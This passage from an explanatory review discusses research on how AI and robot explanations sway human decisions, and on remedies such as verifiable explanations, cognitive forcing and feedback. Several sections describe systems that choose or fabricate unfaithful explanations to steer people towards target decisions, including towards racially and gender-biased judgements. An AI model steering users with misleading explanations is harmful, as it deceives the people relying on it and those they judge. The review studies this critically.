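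People's gains also depended on the robot being there. After each phase with iCub, participants attempted 20 puzzles taken from positions where they and the robot had chosen different moves. People who had followed fewer than half of its suggestions mostly failed to reproduce iCub's moves, while those who had followed more than half reproduced them about half the time. *Natural Born Explainees* attributes the team's wins mainly to the robot's persuasiveness, not to the participants' skill.

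Personality seemed to matter too. More agreeable people followed iCub more often, as did people who scored higher on "negative agency", roughly the sense of not being in control of one's own actions. But Matarese and colleagues found no links between personality and behaviour during training at the power plant, with either the robot or the computer. With 22 people in each sample and many traits to test, neither finding is reliable.

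No Connect 4 players got the same advice from a screen, so the experiment can't show that iCub's body made the advice persuasive. It does show that two explanations from the same robot, with the same gesture, can differ in how much they influence people. A designer might increase compliance by changing the examples without changing the robot.

### Wrong advice from a robot

Researchers have worried that people trust robots too much in emergencies, where a wrong direction could be fatal. Matarese and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Nayyar and colleagues in which a simulated emergency robot explained its directions during an evacuation while the crowd was moving differently. People in an evacuation can't check where an exit leads before they choose, and they have to weigh the robot's directions against what everyone around them is doing. A doctor can look for the abnormality on an X-ray,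 so results from evacuations wouldn't apply directly to that setting.

Robot tutors offer a closer comparison, because a pupil can often work out the answer. Bruzzo, Matarese and colleagues (2024), in *Charm or Harm?*, examined how robot tutors affect learning when their guidance is correct and when it is incorrect. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025) studied the same question with high-school students, who answered true-or-false questions while a robot argued for right or wrong answers. The robot expressed more or less certainty through its wording, tone of voice and face. The researchers also examined whether students followed the robot less after it had been wrong.

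A design like that can estimate how often people accept both correct and wrong advice, which the power-plant and Connect 4 experiments couldn't do. But some doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong advice that came with written reasons, so a student who accepts a robot's wrong answer might have accepted it from a screen too. To attribute the acceptance to the robot's body, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets the same wrong arguments without a robot.

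A robot's physical presence could make people either more or less likely to accept its advice. They might feel rude disagreeing with a friendly robot beside them, and so accept more of its advice, right or wrong. They might also remember a robot's mistakes better than a computer's, and so become warier after the first one. A body would make people worse at telling good advice from bad only if *b* rose more than *a*, for example because they looked at the robot instead of the evidence.

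A fair test would randomly assign people to a robot or a screen, with both giving the same mixture of right and wrong advice in the same voice. The robot would point for half of its group and keep its arms still for the rest, to separate the effect of pointing from the effect of having a body. The test would also have to be much larger than the experiments so far. An experimenter would need nearly 400 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%. The number would be higher if each person made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

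## Can a system choose its explanations to move people towards a decision?

A system can predict how a person will respond to different explanations and then show the one most likely to produce a chosen decision. Explanations chosen this way changed people's decisions when they judged incomes and criminal defendants, for better or worse depending on which decision the researchers were aiming for. Results from simulated stock trading, where the cues included heatmaps and a robot's gestures, are less certain because people's earnings varied widely.

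### How the system makes its choice

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) describe X-Selector, which chooses the explanations to show. They then built DynEmph, which chooses the explanations a robot stresses.

Both systems help people trade one company's shares in a simulation. A neural network looks at a chart of recent prices and estimates how likely the price is to rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2% or do neither. For every chart, GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote two sentences in support of each outcome, however unlikely. X-Selector also has three heatmaps of the chart, one for each outcome. It can show or hide each of the six sentences and three heatmaps, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

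DynEmph's robot reads the sentences aloud. It stresses some of them by raising the pitch of its voice, swinging its left arm and lighting up the rims of its eyes. It can stress the sentences for none, one or two of the outcomes, which gives seven patterns.

Two more programs guide the choice. A user model predicts what the person will do after each possible presentation. Another program, trained to make as much money as possible, works out what the person should do. Its answer is the target, and participants never saw it. DynEmph then takes four steps:

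1. It gets the target, which is a number of shares to hold.
2. For each pattern of emphasis, the user model estimates the probability that the person will end up holding 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 shares.
3. For each pattern, it multiplies each holding's distance from the target by the probability of that holding, and adds up the results.
4. It uses the pattern with the smallest total.

In symbols, the system picks the presentation *x* that minimises

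expected distance = Σ *P*(*d* | *x*, *c*) × |*d* − target|

where *d* is the number of shares the person might hold, *c* is everything else the user model takes into account, such as the date and the person's earlier trades, and the sum covers every possible holding.

Suppose the target is 300 shares and there are two possible presentations.

| | Holds 0 | Holds 300 | Holds 500 | Expected distance from 300 |
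|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 200 = 190 |
| Presentation B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 200 = 120 |

The system chooses B.

X-Selector uses a slightly different rule, which compares the person's average predicted decision with the target. The average for B is 0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 500 = 300 shares, so X-Selector would give B a perfect score, even though the user model predicts only a 50% chance that the person will hold 300. It would give the same score to a presentation with a predicted 40% chance of holding nothing and a 60% chance of holding 500. DynEmph's rule would give that presentation an expected distance of 240 and reject it.

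Both rules score an explanation only by its predicted effect on the person, so a false sentence would score the same as a true one with the same effect. GPT-4V generated arguments for three outcomes, and on any given day at least two of them won't happen. Its sentences might still describe the chart accurately, just as true details in an X-ray report can support a wrong diagnosis.

The system picks the explanation most likely to lead people to the target decision, whether that decision is good or a mistake. Accuracy matters only in the choice of target, so even an explanation that leads people to a good decision may be misleading.

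The chosen explanations don't have to match the network's forecast either. The target was sometimes to buy shares when the network rated a fall or little change as most likely. When the target was to buy a moderate amount, X-Selector might show only the heatmap for a price rise, with no text. People could at least compare the explanations with the forecast, which appeared as a bar graph.

### Choosing which explanations to show

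In the X-Selector experiment, participants started with three million virtual yen and traded for 60 simulated days. Each day they entered an order based on the price chart alone, then saw the forecast and explanations and entered a final order. Fukuchi and Yamada chose one period in which the network's forecasts were right 75% of the time and another in which they were right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. They compared X-Selector with showing all nine explanations and with showing only those for the most likely outcome. Each group had 31 to 40 people.

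In the period with good forecasts, people's decisions followed the target more closely with X-Selector than with either alternative, and they finished with more money. But they were behind until day 16. The price rose for most of that time, and the simpler strategy of showing explanations for the most likely outcome gave people reasons to buy for 12 days in a row.

In the period with poor forecasts, X-Selector didn't bring people's decisions closer to the target, and its users earned less than people who saw all nine explanations. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people noticed how unreliable the AI was and decided for themselves whether to follow it. But among people using X-Selector, how closely they followed the target had almost no correlation with their final assets (0.048), so ignoring the guidance didn't make them richer. The higher earnings of people who saw every explanation suggest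 that people benefit from seeing the case against an unreliable adviser's advice.

The user model was also fairly weak. Its predictions correlated with what people did at 0.429, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation. It was trained on earlier participants who had traded the same shares on the same simulated days, and the date was one of its inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that X-Selector could choose explanations well for days that earlier participants hadn't traded.

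### A robot that stresses some of the reasons

In the DynEmph study, participants started with one million virtual yen and traded for 45 days while watching videos of the robot. Fukuchi and Yamada first tried three simple strategies. They then tested DynEmph with one target that was always right because it used the next day's real price, and another that came from the trained program, as it would have to in practice.

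| What the robot stressed | People | Average final assets (million yen) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 1.0079 | 0.0392 |
| Reasons for the likeliest outcome | 38 | 1.0087 | 0.0323 |
| Reasons picked at random, with likelier outcomes picked more often | 88 | 1.0152 | 0.0282 |
| DynEmph's choice, with a target that was always right | 53 | 1.0263 | 0.0434 |
| DynEmph's choice, with a realistic target | 51 | 1.0114 | 0.0345 |

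The result with the perfect target is weaker evidence than Fukuchi and Yamada suggest when they say it proves the concept. The standard deviation in every group was larger than the average gain in any group. By a rough calculation from the table, people earned 11,100 yen more with the perfect target than with random emphasis, with a margin of error of about 13,000 yen, so chance could explain the difference. The gain over no emphasis, 18,400 yen, only just exceeds its margin of error, and the two groups took part in separate rounds of the experiment. With the realistic target, people earned 3,800 yen less than with random emphasis, a difference that chance could easily explain.

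The ranking of the simple strategies also depends heavily on one participant, whom Fukuchi and Yamada excluded. This person was in the group where the robot emphasized reasons for the most likely outcome, and finished with 1.221 million yen. Including them would raise that group's average to about 1.014 million yen, almost the same as the average with random emphasis.

Even if the gain from the perfect target is real, persuasion may not fully explain it. With this target, the robot's emphasis depended on the next day's price, so it contained information about the future. Someone who noticed that prices tended to rise after the robot stressed the reasons for a rise would have been right to follow it. No real system has that information. The experiment also didn't test the same emphasis without a robot, for instance as bold text, so it can't show whether the voice, arm and lights mattered.

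Following the realistic target exactly would also have been profitable, earning 90,000 yen, while holding as many shares as possible throughout would have lost 32,500 yen. People in that group earned 11,400 yen on average, so even with the robot's emphasis, they missed most of the possible gain.

### Four ways of responding to the robot

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, looked more closely at the 51 people in the group with the realistic target. They used a program to sort these people into four clusters with similar trading histories, and named the clusters themselves.

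| Group | People | How they traded | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Stayed closest to the target | Highest |
| Cautious | 10 | Traded the least and followed the target loosely | Second |
| Delayed | 14 | Followed the target but reacted too slowly when it dropped sharply | Third |
| Contrarian | 11 | Moved against the target, especially in the first half | Lowest |

The contrarians may have been reacting to the robot's persistence. When someone's holding was far from the target, DynEmph tended to stress the same point day after day. The target was sometimes wrong, and Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people who felt misled came to see the robot as pushing them, and resisted. If so, the method works worst on the people furthest from the target, because they hear the most repetition. Fukuchi and Yamada propose weaker guidance when the AI is less confident, and for people already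 trading well.

A simpler possibility is that some people buy when a price falls and sell when it rises, whatever a robot tells them. That alone could make their decisions differ from the target. Running the same analysis on people who heard no emphasis would help to separate these explanations.

Fukuchi and Yamada take the variety among the groups as evidence that the system respected people's freedom of choice. Participants could trade as they liked, but the variety is weak evidence of this because people with no robot would also trade in different ways. The sorting method also returns as many groups as the researcher requests, in this case four. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the target was too good for the experiment to show whether people could escape bad guidance. Trading results also can't settle the moral question of whether the freedom to ignore hidden guidance is enough to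 justify it.

Emphasis might also make people's results more alike, though it doesn't always. Final assets varied less with random emphasis than with none, and Fukuchi and Yamada report that emphasis reduced both the number of people who lost money and the number who did exceptionally well. But final assets varied most with DynEmph and the perfect target.

### Making new explanations for good or bad ends

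The trading systems chose among existing explanations, but Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, generated new ones to fit the decision they wanted. Their participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. An AI gave its own answer, with a score for each feature of the case, such as a person's age or a word in the text. A positive or negative score showed which way the feature had supposedly influenced the AI's answer.

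Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people, who saw scores from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, or randomly altered versions of those scores. They used the records to train a small neural network that predicted a person's decision from the case, the AI's answer and the scores. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

They created each new explanation by starting with random scores and adjusting them step by step until the network predicted the participant would make the decision they wanted. Their one restriction was that the scores' total had to support the AI's answer. Suppose the AI thinks someone earns more than $50,000, and the aim is to make the participant disagree. Scores of +0.5 for occupation, −0.2 for age and −0.2 for education add up to +0.1, which supports the AI's answer, even though two of the three features seem to count against it.

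These explanations are unfaithful by design. The procedure doesn't use the AI's internal workings, and it starts from random numbers rather than a real explanation. The restriction may not have constrained the procedure much. The published formula gives a penalty of 1 for breaking the restriction and 0 otherwise, and a flat penalty like that can't guide a step-by-step search towards meeting the restriction. In the harmful version of the reoffending task, the total of the scores correlated with the AI's answers at only 0.38, compared with 0.97 for SHAP. However, Li and Yin found that LIME, which people use in practice, did little better, at 0.40.

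For the harmful test, Li and Yin set targets that discriminated between groups. For example, the explanations pushed participants to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not, or that men earned more than $50,000 and women earned less. Everyone who judged a given case saw the same AI answer, whichever explanations they got. People who saw the altered explanations made less fair decisions about income and reoffending, as measured by the gap between groups in false positives, such as wrong predictions that someone would reoffend. In the task on biased text, the gap in false negatives widened. The evidence for toxic text was borderline. Two measures across four tasks gave eight chances to find an effect, but luck alone would not usually produce three clear results.

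In the helpful test, the target decision combined the AI's answer with a prediction of what people would have decided alone, and was generally more accurate than either one. Compared with LIME and SHAP, the altered explanations made people more accurate at judging income, reoffending and bias. They made people neither clearly better nor clearly worse at identifying toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

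Both tests used the same procedure with different target decisions, so someone who has built the helpful version can produce the harmful one by changing only the list of targets.

Li and Yin also conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong with the altered explanations. Participants rated them about as useful, transparent and satisfying as the standard ones. One exception was the harmful version of the toxicity task, where participants trusted the AI less than they did with LIME. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, and the survey didn't ask whether anything seemed odd. The ratings therefore show that altered explanations can seem as good as standard ones, but not whether people could spot the alteration if they had a reason to look for it.

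### Choosing among written reasons

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to written reasons for the income and reoffending tasks. For each case, the language model GPT-4 wrote a short comment on how each feature might have contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers gave GPT-4 no information about how the AI worked, and told it that the aim of the study was "enhancing human trust in AI system advice". Showing people all the comments at once, or one at a time in random order, didn't significantly improve their decisions.

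The researchers then trained a user model on people's reactions. After each comment, a participant clicked to agree or disagree, and the model updated its estimate of what that person would decide. The system chose the next comment to make the target decision as likely as possible, taking into account the comments it could show later, and stopped when no remaining comment would help. As in the helpful test on altered scores, the target combined the AI's answer with a prediction of the person's own answer.

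People who saw the chosen comments accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw no comments, all the comments or comments in a different order. They didn't reject correct answers significantly more or less often. In the terms used earlier, *b* fell while *a* stayed about the same, so discrimination probably improved. In the reoffending task, people working alone gave many of the same wrong answers as the AI without seeing its answers. People who saw the chosen comments gave those wrong answers less often.

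The improvement in overall accuracy was less consistent. For income, people who saw the chosen comments were significantly more accurate than people who saw none, but Li and colleagues report no significant advantage over showing every comment. For reoffending, the chosen comments had a significant advantage over showing every comment, but not over showing none. The chosen comments took less time to get through, because people saw about three per case for income and two or three for reoffending, compared with nearly five when the order was random. In a follow-up experiment that matched the number of comments, people were still more accurate with the chosen ones, so showing fewer comments doesn't explain the benefit.

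Participants' improvement in separating right AI answers from wrong ones came largely from the system's judgement. When the target matched the AI's answer, about two thirds of the chosen comments supported that answer. When the target differed, only 11% did for income and 15% for reoffending. A participant who followed most of the comments would have rejected more wrong answers without learning how to recognise them.

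No group was shown the target and told where it came from, so the experiment can't show whether choosing the comments works better than being open about the target.

The system also chose some reasons that a designer might not want to use. It often picked the comment that a person was male to persuade people that the person earned more than $50,000, and the comment that a person was divorced to persuade them otherwise. Li and colleagues call the method a "double-edged sword" and warn that someone could use it to push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

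Li and colleagues argue that it often doesn't matter if the comments don't match how the AI really works, because they can still draw attention to important features and make people think. The better decisions give this argument some support, but it applies only when the aim is a good decision in the case at hand. They accept that people could come away with a false picture of how the AI works, and that a well-written comment could hide the AI's biases.

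### Explanations matched to each person

A system can steer people without having a target decision. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested explanations that matched each person's own way of deciding. Designers might match explanations this way simply to make an AI easier to understand. The 167 participants first made decisions without help, and the researchers used those decisions to estimate how much weight each person gave to each criterion. Participants then completed 50 trials in which they made an initial decision, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and decided again.

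The AI's answers were always the original ones. Only the explanation changed, by mixing the weights the AI had used with the weights the person seemed to use:

weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × person's weight

The explanation shifts from the AI's criteria to the participant's as α rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI judges income mostly by education, with weights of 0.6 for education and 0.1 for working hours, and the participant's weights are the reverse. At α = 0.75, the explanation gives education a weight of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225 and working hours 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.475. The participant would read that the AI had relied mainly on working hours, which is false.

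| Task | Agreement with the AI as explanations became more like the person's own criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether someone earns more than $50,000 | Rose when α was 0.75 or higher |
| Whether someone would want a second date | Rose when α was 0.75 or higher, and also at 0.25 |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | No significant change |

The results for income and dating fit the field experiment in which job counsellors became more confident when an algorithm's stated reasons matched what they already believed. The income and dating results are better evidence that the match matters, because Yang and colleagues varied it at random while keeping the AI's answers the same. Matching also reduced the differences between people in how easily the explanations influenced them. However, the measure of agreement counts right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show how many of the extra agreements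 were mistakes.

In the reoffending task, people's decisions stayed cautious, but their trust in the AI and their satisfaction rose, most noticeably when α was 0.75 or higher. Yang and colleagues see a risk that people will come to rely on the AI too much without realising it. The extra trust didn't change how often people agreed with the AI during the experiment, but it could lead to over-reliance if it affected later decisions.

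After the trials, the researchers revealed the adjustment and asked participants what they thought of it. For the high-stakes task of predicting reoffending, 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations this way. Almost everyone (95.2%) said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. People were more willing to accept adjusted explanations for dating, but they still generally expected to be told.

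People liked the explanations about reoffending more when the researchers had adjusted them, but most objected once they learned of the adjustment. A company that tracked only satisfaction would have concluded that its users approved. People who have just learned that someone misled them may be especially keen on disclosure, so the percentages could be lower in another setting. The experiment also didn't test whether disclosure works, because nobody knew about the adjustment while making decisions. People told beforehand might have discounted the explanations or agreed with the AI just as often.

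## When do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answer easier to check. Most explanations that researchers have tested don't do this, and their average benefit is small. Designers can also change how people receive the advice, for instance by asking people to give their own answer first. Some of these changes help people tell good advice from bad, while others mainly affect how much advice people accept.

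### What the pooled studies show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation were more accurate than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person. But they were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw the AI's answer alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If one standard deviation is ten percentage points, the 0.09 difference is about one extra correct decision in a hundred.

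Even this estimate may be too high. The extra gain was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those where Haag had some concerns, and 0.28 in the few at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average drops to 0.07, which could be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The analysis also covers only overall accuracy, so it can't show that explanations helped anyone catch a mistake.

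A second analysis suggests that explanations work better when people find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. That meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The table breaks down the results for AIs that gave explanations.

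| | Number of results | Difference from the better of person or AI alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When the AI gave no explanations, learning the correct answers made no clear difference.

The negative figure means that people who saw explanations did worse than the AI alone would have, but the explanations may still have helped them. For example, if an AI is right 90% of the time and its explanations raise people's accuracy from 70% to 85%, the result still counts as a loss.

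Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This claim goes further than their evidence, as they partly acknowledge by calling the analysis far from definitive. Only ten of the 74 studies told people the correct answers, and none assigned this feedback at random, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern still held when the researchers accounted for other study features one at a time.

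### Checking an answer instead of solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, and has to solve the maze only if the path fails.

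A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but if the AI's path goes through a wall, the maze may still have one. How useful a path is also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

Highlighting the evidence behind an AI's answer lets people verify some answers but not others. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading it. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the AI is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Most heatmaps on X-rays have the same limitation, because highlighting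 a patch on the lung doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

An AI can also give a correct answer but a bad reason for it. Even someone who notices the bad reason and doesn't reject the answer has to work out the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves them no effort.

On this account, faithfulness matters less for a single decision, because people can check a drawn path even if the AI found the exit another way. The account also fits Kayser and colleagues' results for text combined with a heatmap, where doctors could check one against the other.

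Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier work. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern may look stronger than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and it is easy to see an explanation that worked as one that people could check. A stronger test would deliberately vary how much effort checking takes.

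### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. In some conditions it also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

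The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A simple version of that trade-off is that checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *v* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *s* is the chance that a check leads to the right answer when it is, *v* is the value of being right, and *k* is the effort of checking. The experiments changed *k* and *v*:

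- **Difficulty of the maze.** A highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on grids of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help on the larger of these. On 50 × 50 grids, where checking without a path took much more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see it.
- **Effort of reading the explanation.** Some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw a highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation.
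- **Obviousness of the error.** In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer, though the group had only 15 people, who saw about three wrong answers each.
- **Payment.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. If a check always works, the expected benefit of checking rises from 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents to 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents.

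In a final experiment, people gave up more pay for a highlighted path in harder mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

In the hard mazes, the highlighted paths seem to have helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, because overall accuracy rose too. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so accuracy could rise only if acceptance of correct answers fell by less than a quarter as much as acceptance of wrong ones. If people had just rejected more answers regardless of whether they were correct, their accuracy would have fallen.

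These results are evidence against the idea that people can't help overrelying on AI. But the mazes are an ideal case, because anyone can see a line cross a wall, whereas it takes a trained doctor to tell a lung edge from a fold of skin. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that the explanation for each wrong answer contained a visible error, and they point out that ordinary heatmaps give much less complete information. The trade-off also implies that people will check less as AIs improve, because *q* gets smaller.

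*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, describes a finding that also fits the verification account. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it.

### Making people answer first or wait

If an explanation is hard to check, a designer can try to make people put in the effort by using cognitive forcing functions, which are changes to a task that interrupt quick judgements and prompt careful thought. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how people in these fields use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to consider an alternative first.

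Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. With the simple designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made them answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted advice. The table combines the three forcing designs because their results didn't differ significantly, and it covers only meals where the AI was wrong.

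| | Simple designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Got the whole answer right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong answer | 30% | 26% | n/a |

Forcing people to think reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The drop from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

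Overall accuracy didn't improve, because people also followed less of the correct advice. They picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with the simple designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, acceptance of correct advice must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%. Acceptance of wrong advice fell further, so discrimination rose from about 0.08 to 0.19. For the whole answer, however, the same calculation gives 0.16 with the simple designs and 0.15 with the forcing designs. Forcing seems to have helped people judge which ingredient to remove, but not the complete suggestion.

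One reason may be that people who spot a wrong answer still have to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell whether an AI is right. The AI is right only 10% of the time, so they accept its answer in those cases and solve the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, ends up right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, ends up right in 55%. They are equally good at judging advice, but Blake more often replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one.

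On average, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Their ratings of trust and of wanting to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. Still, people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose the highest-rated design could end up with the one that misleads people most. With the forcing designs, people who enjoy effortful thinking got significantly more whole answers right when the AI was wrong. The gain for everyone else could be due to chance, but both groups got better at picking the ingredient.

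Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), all 108 participants answered questions about meals for people with diabetes before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 they had got wrong (42%). Even after answering first, they evidently couldn't reliably tell whether to believe themselves or the AI. Neither asking them reflective questions nor having them state their confidence significantly improved accuracy, but with 18 people per design, the experiment could have missed a useful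 effect. The results for text and visual explanations are hard to use because the abstract reports better accuracy with text, while the results section reports better accuracy with visuals.

### Matching the argument to a person's trust

Forcing everyone to slow down wastes effort when people are already careful. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried intervening only when someone's trust was very low or very high. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

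Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they treated its next piece of advice. When their own diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers used these ratings to decide what to show next. If trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. At those moments, people's "total inappropriate reliance" fell by up to 38% and their accuracy rose by up to 20%. Total inappropriate reliance is the share of correct advice that people reject plus the share of wrong advice that they accept:

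(1 − *a*) + *b* = 1 − (*a* − *b*)

In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, this remedy raised discrimination from 0.165 to 0.318 at moments of very low or high trust, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. The remedy therefore seems to do more than raise or lower acceptance.

Timing seems to matter. Showing the doctors supporting explanations all the time worked less well and lowered their accuracy. People may stop reading explanations that always appear, or stop trusting them after a few bad ones.

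The benefit may be smaller in practice. Each group had only 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. The largest gains appeared only when trust was extreme, and the explanations may have changed who reached that level of trust. People who got a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so part of the benefit could come from the pause. In a separate test, a ten-second pause after the advice, with no added argument, reduced errors when trust was high.

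The method also requires an estimate of how much people trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier decisions, and none reliably detected very low or very high trust. A working system might have to keep asking users, which would take time and irritate many of them. The researchers also acknowledge that encouraging doubt in someone with high trust could make decisions worse if the AI is much better than its user.

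### Showing people how their decisions turned out

Everyone in that experiment learned the correct answer after each problem. Feedback like this can teach people how often the AI is right and what its mistakes look like.

An explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes only if it helps them judge individual pieces of advice. Someone who learns that an AI is right 70% of the time still doesn't know which 30% to reject. In Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiment, feedback on a reliable chatbot even made people more likely to follow its one wrong answer.

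Explanations could provide the clue people need to tell when the AI is wrong. A radiologist who sees both the AI's heatmaps and the eventual diagnoses might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when the highlighted patch covers a chest tube. This would explain why Berger and colleagues found a link between feedback and better results only when the AI gave explanations. They also looked at three studies that recorded individual decisions, and found that people learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signals. An experiment that randomised both feedback and explanations, and recorded acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, would be a much better test.

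Feedback is easy to give when the answer is known, as in training. At work it may come months later or never. A bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, so its staff learn only about mistaken approvals.

### Keeping the advice out of sight

The most radical remedy is not to show people the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, the reanalysis of ten datasets, Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. Nobody has to judge an explanation, so a persuasive one can't mislead anyone.

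The researchers simulated this by combining judgements that people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, the simulated method was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | First person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides |
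|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer matched the AI's when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| Discrimination | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The procedure barely helps distinguish the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. It mostly makes the AI's answer the final one more often, so far more of its mistakes are accepted. Accuracy rises because the AI was right in more of these disagreements (about 21 of every 100 cases) than it was wrong (about 13 of every 100). The procedure therefore gains roughly 21 × 0.37 ≈ 8 correct answers per 100 cases and loses 13 × 0.33 ≈ 4. A hospital that cares most about catching the AI's errors might reasonably prefer to show doctors the advice.

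It also needs people who are good at the task. If everyone's errors are independent, people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, then

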